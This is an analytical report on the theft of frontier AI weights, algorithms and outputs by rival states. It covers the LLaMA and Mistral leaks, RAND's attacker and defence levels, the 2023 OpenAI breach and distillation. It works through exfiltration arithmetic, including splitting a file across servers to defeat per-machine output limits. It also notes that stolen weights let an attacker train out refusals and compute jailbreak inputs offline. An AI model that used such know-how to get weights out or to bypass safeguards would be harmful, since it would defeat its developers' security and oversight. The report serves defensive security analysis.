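# Frontier AI Intellectual Property as a Strategic Asset, and Its Theft by Rival States

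## What counts as intellectual property in frontier AI

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build such models. Their most valuable property is information: the file of learned numbers that makes up a finished model, the model's design, and the unpublished methods their researchers developed. People usually call all of this intellectual property, though the term is a poor legal description. Governments increasingly treat the same information as a strategic asset, since a rival state that obtained it could run or build an advanced model without paying for years of research.

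### From chips and text to a finished model

The three main inputs to a model are computing power (compute), data and algorithms. Engineers first choose the architecture, meaning how many layers of calculation the model has, how large they are and how they connect. The connections carry numbers called weights, which are random until training adjusts them. Chips run text through the model in small pieces called tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program shifts each weight slightly to make the true next token more probable. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, used 15.5 trillion tokens to train its Kimi K2 model. Three English words make about four tokens, so this is nearly twelve trillion words.

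A second stage, post-training, makes the model useful for work. The model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and further training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The finished model is stored as a file.

The leading American companies keep their files secret, so the clearest example is Chinese. In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, stored mainly in four bits (half a byte) each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to a deployment note on Hugging Face, because some of the numbers take more room. A portable drive from an electronics shop can hold that much. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited an outside estimate that put OpenAI's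 GPT-4 in the terabytes too.

Running a model takes more hardware than storing its file. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, an open-source project for serving models to users, explains that a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can barely hold Kimi K3, and that an operator using B200 chips needs at least sixteen.

Moonshot published a detailed technical report and three training infrastructure technologies as well as the weights of Kimi K3 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The weights, the account of how engineers built the model, and the infrastructure for training it are separate assets, and a company can give away or lose one without the others.

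### The assets one by one

The broadest category is algorithmic insights, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, defines as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training itself, such as architectures, ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws (which predict how performance grows with a model's size and training). Others are post-training techniques, and a third group makes finished models run faster or answer better. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public. It includes architecture, but the table below lists architecture separately because a thief who takes weights also needs it.

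| Asset | Form and size | Who has to handle it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One set of files, in the terabytes | Servers use them constantly; few people need to read the whole file | Run the model free of the owner's restrictions, or retrain it for another purpose |
| Architecture | Settings, diagrams and code; the main figures for Kimi K3 fill about twenty lines on Hugging Face | Researchers improving the model, engineers making it efficient | Run stolen weights, or train a new model with the same structure |
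| Other algorithmic insights | Anything from a few spoken sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe | Sometimes a handful of researchers, often most of the technical staff | Train or run better models on the same chips, for several generations |
| Training data | Trillions of tokens, plus tasks and examples made in-house | Data engineers, contractors and commercial suppliers | Skip the work of collecting, cleaning and writing it |
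| Design of the computing systems | Hardware plans, and software that spreads work over many chips | Infrastructure engineers and suppliers | Get more useful work out of each chip |
| Outputs and reasoning traces | Text, in whatever quantity a customer pays for | Every customer | Train another model to imitate the first |

Companies have less control over training data than over their other AI assets. As RAND notes, developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a rival can often get it from the same sources. The data a company created itself and its methods for filtering data are more likely to be worth stealing.

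The value of good computing system design is easy to underrate. For Kimi K3, the vLLM developers added a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass. This raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on the same sixteen chips. Rewriting one bookkeeping step cut its running time from 870 microseconds to 34 and made the whole system respond 6% faster. Neither change altered the weights. A laboratory that knows dozens of such techniques can get the output of a larger stock of chips than it bought.

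Outputs are an unusual item on a list of secrets because AI companies sell them. Customers use a model through an API, an interface that takes their requests and returns answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. Some models also return a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. Kimi K3's API always returns one, according to its Hugging Face page. A developer who collects enough answers and traces can train a second model on them, a technique called distillation. Traces are more useful for this than answers alone because they show the working as well as the result.

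### A capability now, or the means to build the next one

Most of the security debate rests on the distinction Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw between weights and insights. Someone who steals a weight file can run the model straight away, and can adjust it and profit from it without doing any research of their own. A stolen insight does nothing by itself, but it gives its new owner a "generative advantage": the same training method or architecture can improve one model after another, and in this respect some insights are worth more than any single model.

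Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. A rival that obtained this method before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable, and the benefit would have compounded, even though the theft would not have given it a model to deploy.

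A training recipe helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, so the same document might be worth billions to one government and almost nothing to another. A thief without those resources could still sell the recipe to someone who has them, or use it to close one particular gap.

Stolen weights may not be usable immediately. RAND names two requirements: enough compute to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture, which an expert might be able to infer from the weights. The experience with Kimi K3 suggests a third, which is software adapted to run the model efficiently. Even with a published design and code from Moonshot, the vLLM developers had to redesign how their program stores and reuses earlier calculations before it could serve the model efficiently. Someone who stole an American model's weights would get no such help from its developer. This would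 probably delay a capable state and leave it with a worse service, but it would not make the weights safe. It might stop a small criminal group entirely.

The two categories also overlap. Weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out in a footnote, so a thief who takes the weights may learn some of the methods too. Stolen weights also become outdated in a way that the best insights don't, because the file stays the same while its owner trains a successor. Insights lose their value too, but this can take anywhere from weeks to years, depending on how soon somebody else makes the same discovery or finds something better.

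### Where the law stops

Intellectual property law has three branches that might cover these assets, and each covers some of them.

Copyright protects expression by a human author, including the source code of a training program. It probably does not protect model weights, because a training process produces them and not a person. The overall structure of a model counts as an idea, which anyone may use. This is the view of the law firm Sidley Austin in Chambers' practitioner guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). The firm found that by mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights.

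A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for publishing the invention. Numbers alone cannot be patented under US law. A method or system built around a new architecture sometimes can be, if it improves how computers or models work, but applying standard machine learning to a new field is not enough. Even when a patent is available, its drawbacks usually outweigh its benefits for a laboratory. As a post on the patent-law blog Written Description (2025) explains, the invention can be published within eighteen months, and the owner would then struggle to detect infringement because outsiders cannot see which training algorithms a competitor uses.

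The remaining form of protection is the trade secret, which the U.S. Code defines as information of almost any kind that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Weights, architectures, private data and training methods can all qualify. So can "negative know-how", the knowledge of which experiments failed, which neither patents nor copyright would protect. European law leads to a similar conclusion. The French intellectual property firm Dreyfus (2026) concludes that a trained model fits none of the traditional regimes, including Europe's special right in databases, and that secrecy is the most coherent protection for its weights.

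Trade secret law has deliberate gaps, however. The U.S. Code's definition of "improper means" includes theft, bribery and espionage, but expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery. A court also cannot use the civil remedy to stop an engineer from taking a job with a competitor. It can set conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, and the engineer's knowledge alone is not enough.

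Outputs fit the categories of intellectual property worst of all. American law gives no copyright in text produced entirely by a machine, and a company can hardly call an answer secret after selling it to a customer. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, treats secrecy as particularly effective where outsiders see only a model's output. That is true of the weights, but secrecy offers less protection when a competitor can train its own model on the outputs, and whether such training is unlawful remains in dispute.

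When officials and security researchers talk about the theft of AI intellectual property, they mean more than copyrights, patents and trade secrets. They include know-how that employees may lawfully carry in their heads and model answers that any subscriber can read. Their test is whether a company or country would lose its lead if a rival obtained the thing. When Congress created a federal civil claim for trade secret theft in 2016, it even added a rule, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions, that the new sections are not a law "pertaining to intellectual property" for the purposes of any other Act.

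### What a state would gain

The most obvious motive for stealing a model's weights is to use the model. A company that offers a model through an API can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. A government that holds the weights can run the model without these controls. Its intelligence service could have the model search secret documents without showing them to a foreign supplier, and its military could retrain the model for work that the original developer forbids. RAND names cybersecurity and biotechnology among the areas where misuse is a concern.

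How much a state gains from stealing model weights depends on the models it already has. In a July 2026 comparison on Hugging Face by the Chinese developer Moonshot, its own Kimi K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader test, the American model led by 53.3% to 43.5% when neither used tools. For China, then, the weights of an American model released that summer would have filled gaps more than they would have provided something it lacked entirely. A country with no strong model of its own would gain far more, provided it had the chips to run the stolen one.

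The second motive for theft is money. According to Epoch AI data charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times what it did when GPT-4 appeared in 2023. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI study, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only some $500 million paid for the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. A thief who stole the weights would avoid both costs. A thief who stole only the recipe would still have to pay the $500 million, but might avoid a good share of the other $4.5 billion. It would not avoid all of it, because some of that money bought data and research for other projects. Spending has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's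 *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that figure is not limited to training.

If followers save this way, they should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. Denain and Wu tested this on two Chinese companies that had published accounts to go public. They estimated each final run's cost from the number of calculations, the speed of the chips, the fraction of that speed actually used and the hourly rent. MiniMax's estimated share was 22.6%, well above OpenAI's 9.6%, as the idea predicts, but Z.ai's was 12.3%, close to OpenAI's. Much of MiniMax's excess also depends on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies with wide margins of error cannot settle whether followers save this way.

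A state that cannot get enough chips has a third motive for theft, because better algorithms would let it do more with the chips it has. Researchers measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to the research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on. At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.8 times each year, so a laboratory with methods one year newer could match a rival that has nearly three times its chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on about a tenth of the compute.

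The factor of 2.8 is better read as an upper limit on what theft could add. Much of the progress in those years came from published work, especially the transformer architecture, and rivals could use that work for free. A thief gains only what the leading companies kept secret. That part may well be growing as companies publish less, but nobody outside them can measure it.

### Four routes out, and three degrees of state involvement

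RAND's researchers count 44 techniques that an attacker might use against algorithmic insights. The public cases come down to four routes.

The most familiar route is intrusion, in which hackers enter a company's systems and copy out what they find, which security engineers call exfiltration. This is the obvious way to steal a model's weights, though the weight file is so large that defenders have a chance to notice. Insiders already have access and can take documents, code or designs while appearing to do their ordinary work. Know-how can leak without anyone copying a file, through a new job, a conference talk or a conversation at a party, and the person who passes it on may have broken no law. Finally, a customer can query the model through its API, perhaps millions of times, and train another model on the replies.

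Knowing which of these routes was used is not enough to establish what part a government played. Accusations against "China" in particular tend to conflate three situations that require different evidence.

**Theft by a state** means that a government's officers, or hackers and agents working on its orders, take the information. To establish this, an investigator has to connect the operation to the government, for instance through infrastructure, payments or instructions. The thief's nationality does not establish that connection.

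**Theft for a state's benefit** depends on the thief's purpose, even if the government never asked for the material or knew it was coming. American law treats it as a separate crime, economic espionage, which *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes alongside the ordinary theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality". An individual faces up to 15 years in prison under the U.S. Code. The ordinary offence carries up to 10 years and requires instead that the thief intended someone other than the owner to profit and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed.

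**Tolerated copying** has the loosest connection to the state. A company copies a competitor for commercial reasons, and its government knows, or could easily find out, but does not stop it. The state may eventually benefit from a stronger industry, but that alone does not show that it directed the copying, which may not even be a crime.

The last two can be hard to distinguish where a government is involved in business. A company counts as a foreign instrumentality under the U.S. Code if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it, so stealing for such a company can be economic espionage even when the motive looks purely commercial. A private company that merely operates under a permissive government does not meet that definition. Prosecutors would need evidence of government control, which public accusations seldom include.

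## Model weights: two leaks and what a state theft would take

Two companies have publicly lost control of a leading model's weights: Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both had given the file to outsiders, and in each case one of them apparently passed it on, so no break-in was needed. Nothing suggests that a government was behind either leak. A state would find it harder to get the weights of today's best closed models, because their owners do not send the file to customers or researchers.

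### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and company laboratories could apply for the weights, but had to accept a licence for non-commercial research. About a week later somebody posted a link to download them on the message board 4chan.

The link led to a torrent, a file-sharing method in which people who download pieces of a file also send them to others. No central server holds the file, so Meta could not stop the sharing by having one shut down. It asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those on people's own drives. At two bytes per weight, the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked it.

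The leak started an argument over whether AI research should stay open (Guzman, 2023, *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*). *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, favored openness but noted that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright. A Stanford team had just retrained LLaMA to follow instructions, for less than $600, and was holding back the weights while it talked to Meta.

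Meta's control over researchers who obtained the weights legitimately came mainly from the licence they had accepted, since copyright probably does not cover weights at all. The licence did not bind people who downloaded the torrent, because they had never agreed to it. In July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

Mistral's case began in late January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu-1-70B. In early tests by hobbyists, it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model on most tasks and ranked second to GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral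 CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*.

Mensch described the file as a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Quantising a model means rounding its weights so that each takes up fewer bits; at four bits each, 70 billion weights fill 35 gigabytes. A watermark is a hidden mark that investigators can use to trace whose copy leaked, but not to recover it. Mensch only suggested that the poster credit Mistral, and did not try to get the copy back.

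The 2024 RAND study of weight security identifies only one definite permanent leak of a leading model and treats a second as arguable. That caution seems right, because OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the LLaMA leak, and Mistral had already moved on from the model it lost. The cases are better evidence about access than about hacking, because a company's own firewalls can't protect copies of the weights it has given to outsiders.

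### No confirmed theft since

As of early December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The intruder who read OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023 did not reach the systems that held its models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based AI companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation, which does not involve taking the models' weights.

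A theft of model weights could go unnoticed or unreported. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so the owner learns of the theft only if somebody notices the intrusion or the transfer. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* reports that most skilled, persistent intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts interviewed for the study said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew about had never become public. A company that discovered a theft of its weights would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

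Users guessed within days that Miqu came from Mistral, which is some evidence that a government or company offering a stolen model to the public would run a real risk of having it recognised. The risk would be much lower for an intelligence service that ran the model only for its own analysts. The public record therefore makes it unlikely that anyone has yet used stolen weights openly and commercially, but it contains almost no evidence about secret use.

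### What RAND thinks attackers can do

With so few cases, the debate relies heavily on expert judgement, usually starting with the RAND study. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier laboratories, and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and the published literature, they compiled 38 attack techniques ("attack vectors") in nine groups.

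Four groups are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the file. One group is specific to AI and includes exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The others cover unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, or reading the signals that hardware gives off), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. The team generally listed a technique only if someone had used it on a real system, or if the experts thought it likely or said it had been used secretly.

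The study also grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and matches each grade with a level of defence, from SL1 to SL5. This report adds a W, for weights, to the SL labels to distinguish them from RAND's later scale for insights.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Matching defence | Some of what it requires, on top of the levels below |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | WSL1 | Encrypted weights, a log of who opens them, two-step logins |
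| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | WSL2 | Weights on servers only, a watch on every copy, outside testers |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with good access | WSL3 | A few central storage sites, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
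| OC4, ordinary operations of leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover | WSL4 | Limits on output built into hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | WSL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everybody who enters, eight independent layers |

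Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading countries can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A company therefore has to expect routine OC4 attempts, while an OC5 attempt means that a government has made stealing that particular model one of its top priorities.

The experts scored how feasible each of the 38 techniques would be for each grade of attacker, from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). Crime syndicates and insiders score 5 on two techniques, tricking employees and widening access they already have. Ordinary state operations (OC4) score 5 on nine, and top-priority state operations (OC5) on 20. The gap between state and non-state attackers is widest for techniques that use human agents. Planting a spy among job applicants, for example, scores 1 for every grade below OC4, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Bribery is an exception,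 scoring 4 for criminal groups, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

In the study's table, nine techniques are feasible only for states, though the count is eight in the text and "about a dozen" in the summary. They include armed break-ins and reading stray signals from hardware. A company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them.

The experts scored attacks on an imagined average technology company with WSL1 defences, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief a useful step closer to the weights. An 80% score therefore does not mean an 80% chance of getting them. If a theft needs three independent steps in a row, each with an 80% chance, the whole chain has a 51% chance of success. A state that could try three independent chains would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Both results depend on invented inputs, and a well-defended company should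 do better, but they show why a state that can tolerate failed attempts benefits from trying repeatedly.

The scores are also less precise than they look in a table of integers. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and Nevo and colleagues set each score at the rough centre of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, and they were unsure about everything specific to AI. They gave an OC3 group, a category that includes industrial espionage organisations, only a 20 to 40% chance of succeeding with distillation, and noted that the technique could change very quickly.

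### What the defences ask for, and where the companies stand

WSL1 and WSL2 are mostly good practice at any technology company. At WSL3, the defender has to assume that an employee may be the thief, so researchers can no longer open the weight file directly. They send work to the model through software that returns results but gives no easy way to copy the weights. Under RAND's detailed benchmark, at most 100 people can run their own code on the weights, with a cap on the output, at most 50 can enter an isolated room with free access, and at most 20 can make copies. RAND concedes that popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals break these rules, since they need the full weights.

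At WSL4 the defender stops relying on ordinary software for anything critical and enforces the limits in hardware. The defender also uses confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted while working on it, so even the machine's operator cannot read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

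For WSL5, the study concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." A model that serves customers over the internet cannot sit on a completely isolated network, and the special hardware that might reconcile the two did not exist. The study estimated that developing and deploying such measures might take five years, until 2029, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

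The interviewees disagreed sharply about how much of this is necessary. Some believed that WSL3 would stop every attacker, while others held that no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Because taking the first view saves a company a great deal of money and inconvenience, there is reason to ask a company that takes it for evidence.

Among the leading companies, Anthropic has published a comparatively detailed account of its security. On 22 May 2025 it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for its model Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, allowing only approved programs to run on staff computers, and limiting outgoing data. The controls primarily target sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic added in a longer report that its first implementation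 would "almost certainly not be perfect".

ASL-3 aims for roughly the same security as RAND's WSL3, but with a significant gap. Anthropic's policy covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Anthropic therefore does not promise that ASL-3 will stop these insiders, the attackers to whom RAND's experts gave the best odds of success.

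A critical post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, disputes even the narrower claim. (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is the document that contains the promise.) Anthropic's models run in the data centres of large cloud companies, so the post argues that the weights can be no safer than those companies make them, and that a corporate spy on a cloud company's staff would fall within the policy's scope. An Anthropic employee replied that their impression was that the protections do cover people at partner companies who have physical access to the machines but no permission to see the weights, but admitted not knowing all the details of how Anthropic had vetted those partners. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the evidence consists of security arrangements that nobody should publish in full.

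Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised in early 2025, uses RAND's scale and recommends higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. Because this recommendation is for future models, it reveals little about present defences. In its July 2026 follow-up, which applied the approach to insights, RAND wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels. No leading company is known to claim that it could withstand a top-priority operation by a major state.

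### How long it takes to send a terabyte

A weight file has one property that helps the defender, which is its size. If a model has *P* weights of *b* bytes each, and a connection carries *r* bits per second, then the time to send the file is

*t* = 8*Pb* / *r*,

because a byte has eight bits. A model of one trillion weights at one byte each fills one terabyte. At one gigabit per second, a modest speed for a data centre, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At ten megabits per second it takes 9.3 days.

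Limiting outgoing data gives a company time to detect and stop a theft, even if it failed to keep the intruder out. A transfer that takes two hours can finish during one night shift, but an intruder who needs nine days has to keep the connection open, unnoticed, through 27 eight-hour shifts.

Such limits are practical because a language model's legitimate output is small. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second for all its users together, at about four bytes of text per token, sends out 0.32 megabits per second. At that speed, the terabyte would take 289 days. A company could set the limit three times higher to allow for busy hours, and the thief would still need more than three months. Images and video need more bandwidth, and the company sometimes has to move the weights itself, for example to a new data centre. For such transfers, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior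 executive, approve each copy.

A thief can save time by shrinking the file. Rounding the weights makes it much smaller, while ordinary compression helps little because weights look almost random. A four-bit copy of the example model takes up half a terabyte, and RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will settle for one, because such copies still perform decently. The Miqu file was such a copy. Rounding saves less when the owner already stores most weights in four bits, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3.

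The thief might not need the whole file. Many large models are made up of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. RAND thinks a quarter of the weights could be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The next table shows how this changes the example.

| What the thief takes | At 1 gigabit/s | At 10 megabits/s | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 285 years |
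| Four-bit copy, 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy, 125 GB | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 36 years |

The last column uses a limit RAND suggests for a server where researchers may run any code. At 400 kilobytes an hour, rounding and picking out parts of the file make no practical difference. At ten megabits a second, they cut the time needed from nine days to just over one, which is why the study advises defenders to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is.

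Splitting the file speeds up the theft only if the limit applies to each machine separately. A thief who controls 25 servers, each with its own ten-megabit limit, can take a different piece from each and finish in 8.9 hours instead of 9.3 days. If the limit applies to everything that leaves the data centre, splitting saves no time, although smaller transfers may be harder to spot.

RAND's own suggestions show how easy it is to get these limits wrong. It proposes keeping total output below 1% of the weights per year, but it also suggests allowing up to 50 accounts one gigabyte a month each. One account would need 83 years to extract a terabyte, but all 50 together would need only 20 months. A four-bit copy would take them ten months, and a quarter of that copy two and a half. The limit on total output matters most, because an attacker who had taken over the whole research network could use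 every account at once.

The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and hardly disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Who is right probably depends in part on what the servers do. A server that only sends text answers to customers can work under a tight limit, but researchers who study models' internals all day will resent one. Anthropic calls its own limits preliminary. According to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, they are meant to keep anyone from stealing the full weights.

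Even perfect limits would not stop a person from walking out with a drive, and they would not have stopped the LLaMA or Mistral leaks, in which outsiders already had the file. They also don't protect methods and designs, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe. And the approach depends on models staying large. If a file of a few gigabytes could one day do what a terabyte does now, the same limits would offer much less protection.

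### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known account of a state stealing model weights is fictional. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By mid-2026 in the story, OpenBrain has reached RAND's third security level, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese intelligence services believe they can steal the weights with the help of spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They must therefore choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese AI research by nearly 50%, and waiting for a later model that would be more valuable.

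They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. In the most likely version, according to the scenario, the thieves use the credentials of an employee with high-level access, who may not know about the theft. They copy the file from 25 servers at once, about 4% of the weights (100 gigabytes) from each, and hide the traffic among the model's ordinary answers. The operation takes less than two hours. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer too late to stop it, and the American government retaliates with cyberattacks.

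The sum is consistent with the arithmetic above. To send 100 gigabytes in two hours, each server must transmit about 111 megabits per second. A limit of ten megabits per second per server would have stretched the operation to 22 hours, and a strict limit on the total to weeks or months. The scenario therefore assumes either that OpenBrain has no such limits or that the thieves can switch them off. An administrator's credentials might well let them do so, which is why RAND wants the limits in hardware at WSL4.

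The scenario suggests why a government might mount an OC5 operation to steal model weights. The thieves want Agent-2 because it can do AI research, so each month of use speeds up the building of its successors. If models cannot do this, or if the thief lacks the chips to run enough copies, the weights lose most of their value to the thief. The scenario describes one path among many, and its imagined theft is still in the future, so it is not evidence that China has tried or will try to steal weights.

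### What a stolen file would be worth

The number of chips a thief needs depends on what the model is for. A model the size of Kimi K3 runs on a group of sixteen Nvidia B200 chips, and each group can answer many requests at once. An intelligence agency that wants to search intercepted documents or look for flaws in foreign software might manage with a few dozen groups, or several hundred chips. A large programme of automated research, or a service for a whole economy, might need a thousand groups, or 16,000 chips. Running costs are hardly an obstacle for the smaller operation. RAND estimated that running 2024 models cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which is under seven dollars for a million words.

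A country with few advanced chips can therefore use a stolen model for espionage long before it can use it for industry. It also has to decide whether its chips would be more useful running the stolen model or training a model of its own.

The developer's safeguards would not stop a thief for long. Some are separate programs, such as the classifiers with which Anthropic screens questions and answers, and they would not be running on a copy made from the weights alone. Others are refusals trained into the model, which anyone who holds the weights can train out again, usually for a small fraction of the original cost. In this respect a stolen model resembles an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* states the risks of such models in its title.

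A bigger problem for the thief is that the stolen model soon becomes outdated. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by some months, and anyone can download them legally. So a theft is worth only the stolen model's advantage over the best model the thief could have had anyway, for as long as that advantage lasts. If open models are six months behind and the thief needs two months to get the stolen one running well, the thief has four months to use it before open models catch up.

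Four months with a better model looks cheap at $10 million, the cost of an OC4 operation, particularly if the model is good at finding security holes. An OC5 operation, which would take $1 billion and several years, looks like a poor bargain for a country whose own companies are close behind. Researchers cited by CBS News say that China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States. If they are right, the same stolen weights would be worth less to China every year.

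Two things could make a theft more valuable. A thief who breaks in before release gets a longer lead, since companies test and use their strongest models internally before they sell them. An intruder who stays in the network can also take later models, so the $1 billion would pay for a series of models rather than one. For a rival state, this continued access may be the better reason to target a frontier company.

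Stolen weights can also help a hostile intelligence service attack the model's users, even after better models appear, as long as those users still rely on the old one. With the weights, the service can test millions of inputs without the owner seeing them, and compute which ones make the model break its rules or leak data it has been given. It can then use those inputs against the American companies and agencies that run the same model.

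## Hacking of AI companies: the 2023 OpenAI breach and later intrusions

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology. Nobody has publicly tied that hacker to a government. Investigators have since linked China or Russia to several attacks on companies and institutions that work on AI, but no public evidence shows that a state obtained a frontier company's secrets through any of these attacks.

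### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, relies on two anonymous sources who knew about the breach. They said the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, but never got into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* adds that the breach apparently exposed no training data, algorithms, results or customer data. "Algorithms" there probably means program code, since any discussion of how to design a model would involve algorithms.

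OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and according to ITPro, the board learned of it that same month. The public found out about fifteen months later from a newspaper report. The executives saw no need to announce the breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that a private person was behind the intrusion, and they knew of no link to another country's government, so they saw no danger to national security. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

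That belief may well be right, but the evidence for it has never been public, and a company can't easily check it. It can study its own logs, but it can't see who pays a hacker or who buys the material afterwards. Private people also hack for governments under contract. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes contractors whose internet domains the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. They worked for a Chinese company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. Nothing suggests that the OpenAI hacker had a client like that, but OpenAI gave up its best chance of finding out when it didn't call the FBI.

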